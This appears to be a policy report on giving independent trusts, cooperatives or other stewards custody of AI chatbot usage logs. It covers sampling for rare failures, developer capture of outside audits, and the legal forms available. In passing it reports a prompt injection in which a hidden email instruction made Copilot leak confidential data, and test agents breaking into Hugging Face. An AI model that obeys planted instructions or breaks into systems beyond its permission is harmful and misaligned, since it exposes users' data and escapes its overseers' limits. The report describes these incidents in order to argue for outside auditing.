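# Independent Custody of AI Usage Data: Data Trusts, Cooperatives and Other Stewards

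## What AI usage logs contain, who needs them, and how a developer can control them

A usage log is a stored record of what people sent to an AI system and what the system returned or did. The companies behind the large chatbots, including OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini), routinely collect these records, which makes them the data holders. Few outsiders see the records. Nicholas (2024) points out in *Grounding AI Policy* that people use chatbots in private, so they leave none of the public traces that researchers could once follow on social media. Anyone who wants to know how a model behaves with real users therefore depends on its developer for the evidence.

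One possible remedy is to give the records, or control over them, to a steward, a body that decides on behalf of others who may use data, for what purpose and on what terms. A data trust is a steward independent of the data holder that owes a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation of undivided loyalty, to named beneficiaries or a stated purpose. In a data cooperative, the people who contribute the data own and govern the steward, usually with one vote each. Whether either could work depends first on what the records contain.

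### What a log records

The core of a chatbot's log is the conversation: the user's messages, any attached files, and the model's replies. The log also contains metadata. Nicholas lists timestamps, session identifiers, the version of the system, errors, refusals, breaches of the usage policy, and anything the user did to a reply, such as regenerating or flagging it. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026), which compares five consumer services, also lists voice recordings, the "memories" that some products keep about a user, and the risk flags that abuse-detection software attaches to a chat. Even a complete log omits the user's circumstances. In Nicholas's example, a fraudster and someone who finds the subject awkward could type the same request for an email about an unpaid debt.

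An agent, meaning a model that acts through tools such as a web browser or an email account, produces a longer record. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, count every input and output of every component as part of an agent's activity log: the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, web pages and other outside material, the model's written reasoning, and each action it took. Engineers commonly store a model call or tool call as a "span", one timed step in the trace of a whole task. In the system that *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes, five agents each write their own log, so anyone tracing a single request has to join several logs. The test software in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) also saves the full context sent to the model before each call, along with every change to memory and files, so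 a researcher can see what information the model had instead of guessing from the final output.

Even a thorough trace can lack what an investigator most needs. According to *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a tool history may record that an agent sent a message but not which request authorised the recipient, and a booking log may record a purchase but not whether the traveller saw the final fare. Keeping everything would not fix this, and it would expose credentials and private records to people who do not need them.

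Logs also expire. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of business and developer use for 30 days by default, and Google's Vertex AI keeps prompts for 90 days when a classifier flags suspicious activity. Ezell and colleagues reported a similar 30-day default at Anthropic, with up to two years for detected violations, and noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic offer approved customers terms under which they store nothing. One service that Christakis examined extends storage from 30 days to five years if the user agrees to training. Six months after an event, the logs available to a steward would therefore overrepresent flagged conversations and users who had agreed to training.

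### Raw, de-identified and aggregate records

Raw conversations are the text as users typed it, still linked to an account. Developers' staff and contractors can read them. Ferreira (2026), in *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, described hundreds of contractors reviewing ChatGPT logs, some of which contained personal information. De-identified records carry no names or account details, but the text may still identify a person. Linking such a record back to a person, small group or organisation is called re-identification. Aggregate data are counts, rates or descriptions of groups of conversations, with no individual conversation shown.

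A single project may pass through all three stages. For *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026), people sold their ChatGPT or Gemini histories through a data company, Measure Protocol. The researchers received the conversations without direct identifiers, used the raw text only when they needed it for processing, annotation or checking, and published aggregate results. Microsoft skipped the first two stages in *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), where software classified 105,000 randomly sampled Copilot conversations and no human could open the originals.

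Aggregation protects users, but it also gives considerable discretion to whoever chooses the categories and decides what to count. OpenAI's *How people use ChatGPT*, a public page of usage statistics, excludes enterprise customers and the company's coding product, Codex. The page discloses these exclusions, but readers cannot fill in the missing data.

### Who needs which records

Developers use logs to fix faults, catch abuse and improve their products. Christakis found that every major provider now trains on consumer chats by default. Developers already have all the data they need, but the needs of the other three groups are harder to meet.

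Auditors check whether a developer's claims are true. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that this requires secure access to non-public information, and that the access must be ongoing because a conclusion can become outdated within days as the model or its users change. After an incident, auditors need raw records. Researchers showed, for example, that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft's Copilot leak confidential data. Ezell and colleagues observe that the public advisories described the flaw but omitted the intermediate prompts and outputs that would explain why the model complied.

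In other audits, the auditor can write the questions for the model. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied what each one received. More test queries and more computing power did most to improve estimates of a model's bias between two groups, while access to the model's internal workings was decisive for catching a developer that passed off one answer as another. But their data were test queries, and no number of these can show how often real people ask the same thing.

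Researchers need to know how often people ask a given question. *We Need Google Trends for AI* (Marsh, 2026) argues that an alarming answer matters little if nobody is likely to ask the question, but that even a one-in-a-hundred failure matters a great deal if millions of people use the prompt. Good aggregate data may be enough for this purpose. Regulators need much the same figures to rank harms, and they also need some way to check those figures. Nicholas gives the example of Google, which stopped Gemini from answering questions about elections in 2024. Without knowing how many people had asked such questions and what they had asked, nobody outside Google could judge whether the ban mainly blocked falsehoods or kept voters from useful information.

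### Patterns that no single account reveals

Some misuse is visible only when someone examines many users' records together. Suppose a company limits each account to 100 posts a day, and fifty accounts each use its model to write and post the same spam 90 times a day. Each account stays within the limit, so the company would have to search across accounts to find the 4,500 copies they post each day.

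In September 2024, Anthropic used Clio, a tool that groups conversations by topic, to find a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam meant to manipulate search rankings. No single conversation broke the company's rules, but Anthropic banned the accounts, according to *Clio* (2024). Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes a far larger network, in which one operator ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once to harvest the model's answers as training material for a rival, and mixed in unrelated customers' requests to hide the harvesting.

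If the fifty spam accounts were split evenly between two companies, and each company investigated only text shared by more than thirty accounts, each would see twenty-five and neither would investigate. Detection would be even harder if the spammer used one company's model to list targets and the other's to write the messages, because neither company's records would show the pattern. Only a body with records from both could find it, so an independent steward could detect abuse that even a perfectly honest developer could not.

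Privacy measures can hide the same pattern. If a steward removes account identifiers without replacing them with consistent pseudonyms, the fifty accounts appear only as 4,500 unconnected messages. Minimum group sizes can also hide it. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that a joint study by OpenAI, Harvard and Duke released results only for groups of at least 100 users. A ring of fifty would fall below that minimum.

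### How many conversations it takes to find a rare failure

Honest failures can be just as hard to find because they are rare. Suppose a model fails in 1 of every 100,000 conversations. If the failures are independent, the chance that a random sample of *n* conversations contains at least one is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^*n*.

| Random sample | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
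| 25,000 | 0.25 | 22% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 250,000 | 2.5 | 92% |
| 300,000 | 3 | 95% |

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a failure that occurs once in N conversations, an auditor needs about 3N conversations. An auditor who finds no failures in 25,000 conversations can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above roughly 1 in 8,300. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes an experiment set to produce failures at eight different rates, in which the three lowest rates produced none because there were too few trials. A second experiment had to force the failures to happen.

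The AI Observatory, which academics assembled from seven earlier datasets, has 24,521 conversations, according to MIT Media Lab's *We still don't know how people are really using AI*. That puts it at the top of the table, and even 22% is generous because the collection is not a random sample of anyone's users. A larger collection can have the same problem. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) drew 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public set of more than a million ChatGPT transcripts, but excluded non-English, explicit and adversarial ones, so it could not have found failures that occur only in those conversations.

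Such failures are still numerous. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates the expected number of failures in deployed models by multiplying the volume of use by the failure rate. By mid-2025, ChatGPT users were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day, or about 700 million conversations at the Observatory's average of 3.5 exchanges each. A failure that occurs in 1 of every 100,000 conversations would therefore occur about 7,000 times a day.

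Estimating how often a failure occurs takes far more conversations than finding one case. To estimate the rate to within about 10% either way (one standard error), an auditor needs around 100 cases, and therefore some 10 million conversations. No team can read that many, so software has to sort them first, and it makes mistakes. A classifier that wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless conversations would produce about 300 false alarms in a sample of 300,000, alongside perhaps three real failures. Someone must then read the raw text to tell them apart, which a steward with only aggregate data could not do.

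### Four routes of capture

Volume and variety of data are no help if the developer decides what comes of them. Capture is control by the data holder over what a supposedly independent steward collects, studies, publishes or survives on. It can happen by four routes:

1. The developer chooses what data to supply, and so can leave out a product, a period or a type of user.
2. The developer shapes the questions, by writing them, approving them or ruling subjects out.
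3. The developer reviews findings before publication and can delay, edit or block them.
4. The developer controls the money or the ownership, so that the steward cannot afford to offend it.

An investigation in the summer of 2026 involved all four. AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI let three outside researchers examine what happened. They worked on its premises for six days and published their account as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI set the dates under study and assembled the transcripts. The researchers could ask for more data but could not take it from OpenAI's systems themselves. The parties agreed on seven questions, including one added at OpenAI's request, and excluded whether the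 behaviour belonged to a wider pattern. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general terms of the engagement. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse transcripts too long for people to read in the time available.

These terms made capture possible, but they do not prove that it occurred. OpenAI twice invited the researchers back and supplied broader data after they pointed out gaps, and METR states that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. But a body that refuses a developer's money can still depend on it for access. METR writes in a footnote that its work relies on good relationships with companies, and that the risk of discouraging them from inviting outsiders in future affected its judgement calls in drafting and redaction.

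Brundage and colleagues say this is usual in such work, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any outside assessment that uses non-public information. A charter that declares a steward independent does not by itself close any of the four routes.

### A copy, a gate or a set of rights

How much a developer can still control usage logs depends on what the steward controls. If the steward holds its own copy, the developer cannot monitor what people ask of the data or withdraw the answers unless the contract allows it. But the developer still decides what goes into each delivery, and the second copy creates another place from which intimate conversations can leak.

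The steward might instead control query access, in which the data stay where they are and outsiders receive only the answers to approved questions. This avoids creating a second store and could cover the full volume of use, which helps in searching for rare failures. But if the developer's staff run the queries on the developer's machines, the steward needs some way to confirm that they ran the approved query on all the data. This arrangement is highly exposed to the first route of capture.

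The steward might instead control the users' legal rights over the data, such as a right to obtain their own records and pass them on. This depends less on the developer's goodwill, since the request comes from the customer. *OpenAI's Telemetry* (Asimov's Addendum, 2025) describes a small version of this, in which the writer asked ChatGPT for statistics about his own use and then downloaded his history to check them. Most of the figures disagreed. For example, ChatGPT gave 24 active days, while the download showed 29. The download contained his conversations, images and ratings of replies, but not the measurements that OpenAI derives from them.

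One user held 105 separate sessions in a month. At that rate, fewer than 3,000 people would generate 300,000 sessions a month, so a steward built on users' rights could still collect enough records. Selection is the harder problem because people who volunteer their records differ from people who do not. For example, the owner of fifty spam accounts will not volunteer.

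## Proposals for an independent steward of AI usage data

Few people have proposed a data trust or a data cooperative specifically for chatbot logs. Those who want outsiders to see the logs mostly suggest that developers answer researchers' questions, or that users hand over copies of their own chats. A smaller number want a public chatbot that collects its own logs, or a body that can bargain with developers.

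### Queries to the developers' own records

Nicholas described the main options in 2024 for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group in Washington. AI companies could share usage data by publishing statistics, letting researchers analyse the logs, or making it easy for users to donate their chats. Nicholas knew of none that was then sharing such data with outside researchers.

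When a developer publishes usage statistics, it still holds the data, pays for the work and decides what to release. Nicholas suggested that outside experts at least submit the questions. If someone fell ill after following a chatbot's advice, for example, health officials could ask how many people use it to diagnose the same disease. But the company would still do the counting, and it could not easily tell patients from people who were curious or were testing the chatbot after reading the news.

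Developers have since published much more. Marsh notes that OpenAI updates its usage figures every month and that Anthropic has an index of economic use, but argues that the companies still decide how the data is presented and focus on work-related use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has similarly admitted that in its safety reports "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit."

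Marsh wants an equivalent of Google Trends for chatbots. Google Trends is a public tool that shows how interest in a search term rises and falls without showing anyone's searches. With an equivalent for chatbots, researchers could see what people ask about and audit the prompts they really use. Microsoft had given Marsh only coarse keyword counts for an election study with AlgorithmWatch, a research group in Berlin.

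If anyone could look up any term in a tool like Google Trends for AI usage data, developers would no longer choose which questions the data is used to answer. But Google runs and pays for Google Trends itself. An AI company that ran its own version would decide which products to include and how rare a term must be to be left out of the results, and outsiders could not check the counts against the logs.

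Researchers could also work on the logs themselves without taking them away. They could analyse records in a data clean room, a monitored environment that hides the raw text, or have the company's staff run queries for them. As of 2024, nobody had publicly tried either method on chatbot logs, and Nicholas was unsure whether either would protect users well enough.

In August 2026 the Center for Humane Technology (CHT), an American nonprofit, proposed that AI companies build a shared query framework. The proposal is partly modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration's Sentinel System, which lets researchers query health records that stay with hospitals and insurers. CHT says researchers currently need contacts inside an AI company to get access, and may hesitate to publish results that the company would dislike. A shared framework would give them the same means of access to every company's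 data. They could also compare the companies' answers, which might reveal an omission by one company but not one common to all.

CHT wants researchers to see transcripts as well as counts, and to follow an anonymous user from one session to the next, because some harms develop slowly. It advised lawyers for the family of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of using ChatGPT. Researchers looking at only one session would not see the change described in the court filings, from using the chatbot for homework to treating it as a confidant.

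CHT has not named anyone to run the framework or pay for it, and it is still asking researchers what data they need. It concedes that the plan depends entirely on whether the leading companies want to act. The framework would become a steward only if someone independent ran it and could inspect what the answers were based on.

### Copies from users

CHT's second track is large-scale data donation, in which users give copies of their own records to researchers or a steward. It needs no cooperation from the companies, but CHT accepts that the results may represent only the kind of people who donate.

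Nicholas wanted developers to build a tool that sends a user's chats to approved researchers. The developer would screen out bad actors but could not demand final approval of research before publication. Neutral third parties could help approve researchers and projects. They are the closest to a steward in the CDT report, but they would not control the tool. In Nicholas's example, a company could pass on users' prompts but withhold the model's replies.

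Users can avoid that limit by downloading their chats and passing them on. In 2024, ChatGPT was the only one of five leading chatbots that offered a download. *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that most major chatbots now offer one. Users can also install a browser extension that copies what appears on their screens, although this is much harder on phones and companies may try to stop it. Facebook shut down one such project, New York University's Ad Observer, and the US Federal Trade Commission rebuked the company for using a privacy settlement as a pretext.

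Donation can now produce a usefully large dataset. For Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, 73,852 people in the United States shared their ChatGPT conversations for a year. *State of the Prompt* analysed 3.4 million conversations from the adults among them and published only aggregate data. A random sample of 3.4 million conversations would contain about 34 cases of a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations, which is enough to study the failure but too few to measure its rate precisely. However, the panel is not random, because its members chose to join.

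*Beyond Red Teaming*, an early argument for chat donation from the NYU Center for Social Media & Politics, offers a partial remedy for unrepresentative samples of donors. In the center's experience with social media, samples improve when donating takes less effort. Researchers could also survey donors about their backgrounds and attitudes. But the researchers conceded that nobody can directly measure how unusual a group of donors is, so statistical methods cannot correct for it.

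Someone also has to pay for the collection. WildChat gave people free use of models that normally cost money, and a data company paid the contributors to *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*. If a developer does not fund the work, it cannot end it by withdrawing money, but it still decides what a download contains. Diplomatic Courier's *Reimagining AI Data Ownership Models for Prosperity* therefore calls for a law requiring developers to supply complete histories in a standard format, with timestamps and model settings. A model chatbot bill from the Consumer Federation of America raises the related question of users' right to see their own logs, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

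A few groups want contributors to run the collection themselves. The Vana Foundation's ChatGPT Data Collective accepts downloaded chat histories and rewards contributors with digital tokens, according to Techzine's *ChatGPT Data Collective gives users control over their data*. Token holders vote on who may use the data and which tools to fund. This resembles a cooperative, but contributors earn more tokens for more or better data, so some may have more voting power than others. If contributors can sell their tokens, a developer could buy influence. The collective's suggested uses include journaling and personal memory analysis but not audits.

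Nesta, a British innovation foundation, describes another such group, the First International Data Union. It formed after OpenAI improved ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and it aims to keep that kind of data under its members' control. Nesta supports data unions but warns that negotiating for millions of people could be expensive, that a union with few active members could stop serving its members' interests, and that power could corrupt a union as it has corrupted well-meaning technology companies.

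### A public chatbot with its own logs

Nick Vincent, a computer scientist, is consulting on a design that avoids the large developers. Public AI runs a chatbot and holds the logs itself, and each user chooses how much to share. By default, chats stay private but contribute to aggregate data, such as the number of users and the most common topics. Users can opt out by choosing temporary chats or deleting their history. Those who want to share more can let vetted researchers analyse all their saved chats, or can publish particular chats in an open dataset under a licence they choose.

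The large developers could not withhold these records or edit what researchers found in them. But the service both holds the data and vets researchers, so its users have to trust it to do both. According to Public AI's *The Life of a Chat*, the service runs on computing power donated by several organisations, and some prompts go directly to the computers of the organisation that built the model. A donor unhappy with the research could withdraw its support.

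Users can change their minds about researcher access at any time, but published chats are harder to withdraw because other people may have copied them. Someone who publishes under a pseudonym keeps the same one, so researchers can connect that person's chats over time. CHT wants these connections in order to study slow harms, but they also make re-identification easier.

The greater limitation is that Public AI's logs only show how people use the models on Public AI, so someone who wants to know how ChatGPT behaves with its users would learn little from them.

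### Where the bargaining power would come from

The closest earlier design for a trust concerned training data. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposed a national public trust that would collect text and images from the internet, along with paid workers' ratings of models' answers. A board of trustees would manage this material for the public and report regularly to the legislature. Commercial developers would need a licence to train on it.

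In return for the trust's data, developers would pay it a share of their revenue, which could support artists and others whose work the models had learned from. The trust could also require audits and limits on access to the finished models. It would check that participating developers trained only on its data.

The proposal depends on developers lacking a good substitute for internet data. Chan and colleagues argue that a developer would struggle to train a leading model without this data, so it would have to accept the trust's terms. They acknowledge that the trust would lose some of its bargaining power if developers could train on text written by other models.

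With usage logs, the trust would have to ask the developer for data, rather than the other way around, because the developer collects the logs automatically by running its service. A trust that refused to license them would deprive the developer of nothing, and it could hardly charge a royalty for records the developer already had. It would need another source of income and another reason for developers to cooperate.

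Users might provide that reason by acting together. Chan and colleagues point out that one person who withholds data has almost no bargaining power, because a few examples make little difference to a model. If millions of users jointly refused to let a company train on their chats, they would be harder to ignore. A steward could also offer companies something none of them can produce alone, such as warnings about abuse that spans several services.

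The remaining option is to compel developers to negotiate. *Toward Associational Data Rights* (Cochrane, Prewitt and colleagues, 2026) proposes that American law recognise "Data Rights Associations", which would represent users much as trade unions represent workers. Companies would have to bargain with them in good faith, and a neutral arbitrator would resolve deadlocks. A regulator would certify each association, which would owe its members duties of care and loyalty.

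Cochrane and colleagues count a chatbot conversation as data that the user and the company produce together, so logs would fall within the scheme. They want associations to secure privacy, control and a share of the profits. An association could presumably also bargain for an independent audit. But the scheme needs new legislation and active members. Facebook let its users vote on data policies from 2009 but dropped the votes in 2012 because few took part. Cochrane and colleagues blame the design of the votes, which only let users accept or reject what Facebook proposed.

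### Theft, subpoenas and illegal material

A steward that held copies of many companies' logs would give thieves a single target, and would give police and litigants a single place to send a subpoena, a legal order to hand over records. The contents would be unusually sensitive. Nicholas lists medical questions, therapy, sexual conversations and confidential source code among the things people type into chatbots. Some logs could also contain sexual images of children, which would expose the steward to serious legal liability.

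A public body might also face freedom-of-information requests for the data it holds. *Tips on prompting ChatGPT for UK technology secretary Peter Kyle* (Willison, 2025) describes how *New Scientist* used such a request to obtain a British minister's ChatGPT records. Those chats were the minister's own, but a steward inside government would need clear legal protection for other people's chats.

CHT replies that leaving the data in the sole custody of AI companies is even riskier. That is a fair argument for outside scrutiny but a weaker one for a second copy, because the companies would keep their originals and users would face both risks. Query access addresses the objection better but leaves the developer with more control. A donation archive is a compromise, since a breach would expose only people who had chosen to contribute and anyone they had written about.

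### Trade secrets and copied models

Rivals can use a model's answers to train a cheaper imitation. Nicholas cites researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who adapted an open model using 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. They reported that the adapted model reached about 90% of the performance of a leading OpenAI model and cost $300 to train. An auditor needs about 300,000 conversations to find a one-in-100,000 failure, which would be more than enough to help a competitor.

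Nicholas replies that other industries have solved similar problems. For example, drug companies share clinical-trial data with researchers under rules that the Food and Drug Administration manages, and utilities share records of electricity use. Rivals also have other sources of chatbot conversations. Marsh puts the public WildChat collection at more than three million conversations, although CHT notes that many involve obsolete models. A steward's archive of recent logs would be more valuable to a rival, so it would need strict controls on copying. Query access would prevent rivals from obtaining the conversations themselves.

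Companies also fear embarrassment, but the NYU Center for Social Media & Politics argues that secrecy may make it worse. Without evidence about ordinary use, public debate will depend on red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail.

### Consent

People who typed a question into a chatbot did not agree to let a steward read it. Christakis found that users typically cannot assess who may see their conversations or under what safeguards. Contractors already read some ChatGPT conversations. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Europe's highest court has ruled that the company collecting data must inform users. Nicholas warns that people may avoid useful applications if they fear that someone is collecting their data without their knowledge.

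Donation addresses consent most directly, because contributors choose to take part. The NYU Center argues that it works better for chatbots than for social media, where a donor's feed is full of other people's posts. OpenAI's terms, by contrast, give the user ownership of both the prompt and the reply. But people also tell chatbots about their relatives, patients and colleagues, who have not consented. Cochrane and colleagues argue that personal data in general often reveals something about a person's family, friends and co-workers.

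Supporters of query access cannot rely on consent in this way, so they rely on anonymity. CHT calls for a common standard and for tools that remove identifying details from chats. Whether such tools work well enough is a technical question, but even if they do, a user might object to research that reveals nothing about them. Public AI gives users more choice than most services, but users must still act to keep their saved chats out of its aggregate data.

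### Competition law

Competition law restricts what rivals may tell each other, because companies that know one another's sales, customers or plans can coordinate instead of competing. Detailed usage data could reveal which products are growing, which industries use them and what customers find lacking.

Neither Nicholas nor CHT answers this objection, although CHT's framework would require an agreement among competitors. CHT also notes that some companies may be reluctant to support research if their rivals do not. A joint commitment by all the companies is the obvious way to reassure them, but it would also attract a competition authority's attention.

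An independent steward might reduce the problem, because each company could send it data separately. The steward could then publish only combined or delayed figures, so that no company saw a rival's records. These figures would be good enough for research on trends, but too slow and too coarse to catch fifty spam accounts split between two companies. To catch them, the steward would have to match accounts quickly and tell each company only which of its own accounts to investigate. Even that warning would reveal that the customer also used a rival's service.

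## What trusts, companies, cooperatives and contracts can do in law

An independent steward needs a legal form, which determines who can sue it, who can replace its board and who gets the data if it closes. Much of the debate concerns the trust, which English courts developed over centuries for property that one person looks after for another.

### How a trust works

A trust begins when a settlor transfers property to a trustee, who becomes its legal owner but may use it only for the beneficiaries. Suppose a grandmother transfers £100,000 to a solicitor to pay for her grandchildren's education. If the solicitor spends the money on a car, the grandchildren can sue. If the solicitor goes bankrupt, the solicitor's creditors cannot take the money. The grandmother cannot take it back or direct how the solicitor spends it unless she reserved those powers in the trust deed.

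A trust is attractive for usage logs because the founder loses control of them. Lawrence (2016) suggested in *Data Trusts* that people could use existing trust law to share data fairly. In one version, the developer is the settlor, an independent board is the trustee, and the users are the beneficiaries. Jack Hardinges of the Open Data Institute (ODI), a British nonprofit that promotes data sharing, describes similar work with organisations that already hold data.

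Delacroix and Lawrence (2019) propose a "bottom-up" version, in which users are both settlors and beneficiaries. Users would pool their legal rights over their data, and the trustees would negotiate with companies on their behalf. Users could choose among several trusts with different policies and switch between them. Either version needs some property for the trustee to hold.

### Whether a trustee can hold data

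The lawyers who advised the ODI on its 2019 pilots said data cannot be trust property under existing law. Courts had refused to treat data as property in other disputes. For example, a stranger who interferes with someone's data cannot be sued for conversion, the claim an owner brings when someone wrongly takes or uses their goods.

Ben McFarlane, an English property lawyer, replied in Oxford Law Blogs' *Data Trusts and Defining Property* that "property" means different things in different disputes. The House of Lords ruled in *OBG v Allan* that an outsider who interferes with someone's right to be paid a debt is not strictly liable, so for that purpose the debt is not property. But a trustee can still hold that right. For example, the balance of a solicitor's client account is a debt that the bank owes the solicitor, who holds it on trust for the clients. A trust requires the trustee to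 hold a specific right, and English courts have accepted even contractual rights that the holder cannot transfer.

Delacroix and Lawrence also think a trustee can hold data rights, and Lau, Penner and Wong (2019) found the traditional trust a sensible way to manage data. In principle this answers the pilot lawyers' objection. But the trustee then holds a right over the data rather than the data itself, and that right may be worth much less when the records are on a developer's servers.

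A contract might let a steward query a developer's logs. McFarlane sees no difficulty in holding a contractual right of access to a database on trust. But the trust binds only the trustee, and the developer owes only what the contract requires. If a bank pays money to a third party, a solicitor with an account there has no claim against the recipient, because the solicitor never owned any particular money in the bank. Similarly, if the developer deletes half its logs, the trustee can at most sue for breach of contract, and only if the contract required the developer to keep them. The right of access also ends when the contract expires.

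A looser arrangement may give the trustee no right that can be held in trust. McFarlane and Robert Stevens argue that a purely negative right cannot be. Their example is the freedom to walk down a street, which exists only because the walker owes nobody a duty to stay away. Researchers have little more than this kind of freedom if a developer lets them see its logs but can withdraw access at any time.

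A trust would be more useful if the steward, as trustee, held a copy of the logs. The trust would then stop the steward from selling the copy and protect it from the steward's creditors, but it would not oblige the developer to deliver future logs.

American courts and legislatures have not settled which rights over data can be trust property. Houser and Bagby, in *The Data Trust Solution to Data Sharing Problems*, describe a data trust as a bundle of contracts in which an independent fiduciary stands between large technology companies and the public. Hardinges also thinks the British dispute can stay unresolved, because other legal forms can provide independence and fiduciary duties. The National Trust, for example, which looks after land and historic buildings, began in 1894 as a non-profit company.

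### Comparing the legal forms

The answers below follow the law of England and Wales, except for the non-charitable purpose trust, which needs a jurisdiction that allows it, such as Delaware or the Cayman Islands.

| Form | Who can sue the steward | Who appoints and removes the board | Whether the founder can amend or buy it | What happens to the data on winding up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust for beneficiaries | Any beneficiary | People named in the deed; a court can also remove trustees | Can amend only under a power in the deed; has no shares to buy | Goes where the deed directs; may return to the founder if the trust fails |
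| Non-charitable purpose trust | An enforcer, usually named in the deed | People named in the deed | Same as above | Goes where the deed directs |
| Charitable company | The Charity Commission or Attorney General; others with permission | Usually its members | Members can amend, but need the regulator's consent to change its purposes; has no shares to buy | Goes to similar charitable purposes |
| Other non-profit company | The company, or members on its behalf | Usually its members | Yes, if the founder controls enough votes | Goes where the articles direct |
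| Cooperative | The cooperative, or members enforcing its rules | Members, with one vote each | Only if enough members agree | Goes where the rules direct, sometimes to members |
| Contract alone | The other party, and any outsider given that right | The steward's owners or members | Can amend with the steward's agreement; may be able to buy the steward | The steward returns or deletes it, as agreed |
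| Statutory body | People affected, through judicial review | Usually a minister or the legislature | Only the legislature can amend it | Usually goes to a successor |

Privacy law applies on top of all these rules, so a liquidator could not treat an archive of conversations as an ordinary asset to hand to members or creditors.

A trust's beneficiaries can sue, but a person with twenty conversations in an archive has little reason to pay for a lawsuit. The trust deed could give a consumer group the money and power to enforce the trust. It should also specify where the data go if the trust fails, because otherwise they could return to the developer that supplied them.

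A purpose trust serves an aim, such as monitoring AI models, instead of named people. McFarlane explains that English law allows this only if the purpose is charitable. A founder could instead set up the trust under the law of a place like the Cayman Islands and rely on an international convention to have English courts recognise it. Facebook used a Delaware purpose trust for its Oversight Board, which rules on whether to remove content. A purpose trust is weak in that its founder may choose who enforces it. Hardinges also warns that companies have used trusts to hide assets in secretive jurisdictions, so a Cayman Islands steward would face public distrust from the start.

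A charity has a public regulator, which makes its obligations easier to enforce. UK Biobank, which holds health data for research, is a charitable company. Useful research can be a charitable purpose if the charity publishes it, but campaigning to change the law cannot be a charity's main purpose. The founder's greatest power comes from membership, since members usually choose the directors. A developer that was the only member could replace the board, although the UK Supreme Court ruled in *Lehtimäki v Cooper* (2020) that a member of one charitable company owed it a fiduciary duty when voting. Excluding developers from membership would be safer.

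A cooperative is harder to buy because nobody can gain extra votes by investing more. But its board answers to members, whose interests may differ from the public's. Members could vote to license their chats to a developer for a good price, or to stop a study that embarrassed them.

All these forms need a contract with the developer unless users supply the records or a law compels delivery. The contract would have to define what counts as a complete delivery, let the steward check it against the original systems, and allow publication without the developer's approval. English law lets a contract name outsiders who can enforce it, such as a users' association. Once the association has accepted that right, the developer and steward generally need its consent to remove the right, unless the contract allows them to do so without it.

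A statutory body can have powers that no private agreement provides. Hardinges cites Evan Malmgren's proposal that the state seize an anticompetitive platform's user data and give it to an independent trust. The danger then is that the government might want the logs for policing or might protect a favoured national company. Without new legislation, the best choice is probably a charitable company whose members have no ties to developers, with a long supply contract and several years' funding paid in advance. Even then, Hardinges notes, people may not make decisions in the way the legal form requires.

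### Who is responsible for personal data

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Britain's similar law, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, while a processor only follows a controller's instructions. A steward that chooses its own studies must therefore be a controller, alone or jointly with the developer, and not just the developer's processor. It then needs a lawful basis for each use, must inform users and answer their requests, and may owe compensation if it breaks the rules.

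Query access does not remove this responsibility. In 2018, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the operator of a Facebook fan page was jointly responsible with Facebook for visitors' data. The operator received only anonymous statistics, but it had helped decide which characteristics Facebook measured. A steward that sends questions to a developer's servers would be in a similar position.

When a hospital or law firm buys access to a model, it is usually the controller of its staff's conversations, and the developer is its processor. In that case, the developer cannot give the logs to a steward on its own authority. Unless business customers agree to share their logs, a steward might see millions of consumer chats but almost nothing of how businesses use the same models.

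The United States has no general federal law of this kind. California's privacy law applies mainly to for-profit businesses, so a non-profit steward would largely be exempt. Most of the steward's duties to users would have to come from its charter and contracts.

### Whether users can delegate their rights

The GDPR gives people a right of access to their personal data. It also gives them a right of portability, which lets them take data they provided to a company and, where technically feasible, have the company send it directly to another organisation. Portability clearly covers much of what users type, but less clearly the model's replies. It excludes the developer's own inferences about the user.

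A user can generally authorise a steward to make requests in the user's name, as a client authorises a lawyer. The company can check the steward's authority and the user's identity, and the user can withdraw the authority later. This arrangement could be enough for a donation archive.

Transferring the rights themselves to a trustee would be more powerful. McFarlane compares this to a bond trustee, who enforces a loan for many investors at once, but calls the transfer of GDPR rights "a big 'if'". The preamble to the EU's Data Governance Act suggests that users cannot transfer these rights, since it describes them as personal rights that people cannot waive. The GDPR lets users appoint a non-profit body to bring complaints and lawsuits, but that provision does not mention access or portability requests. A European steward would be wise to rely on individual authorisations until a court decides.

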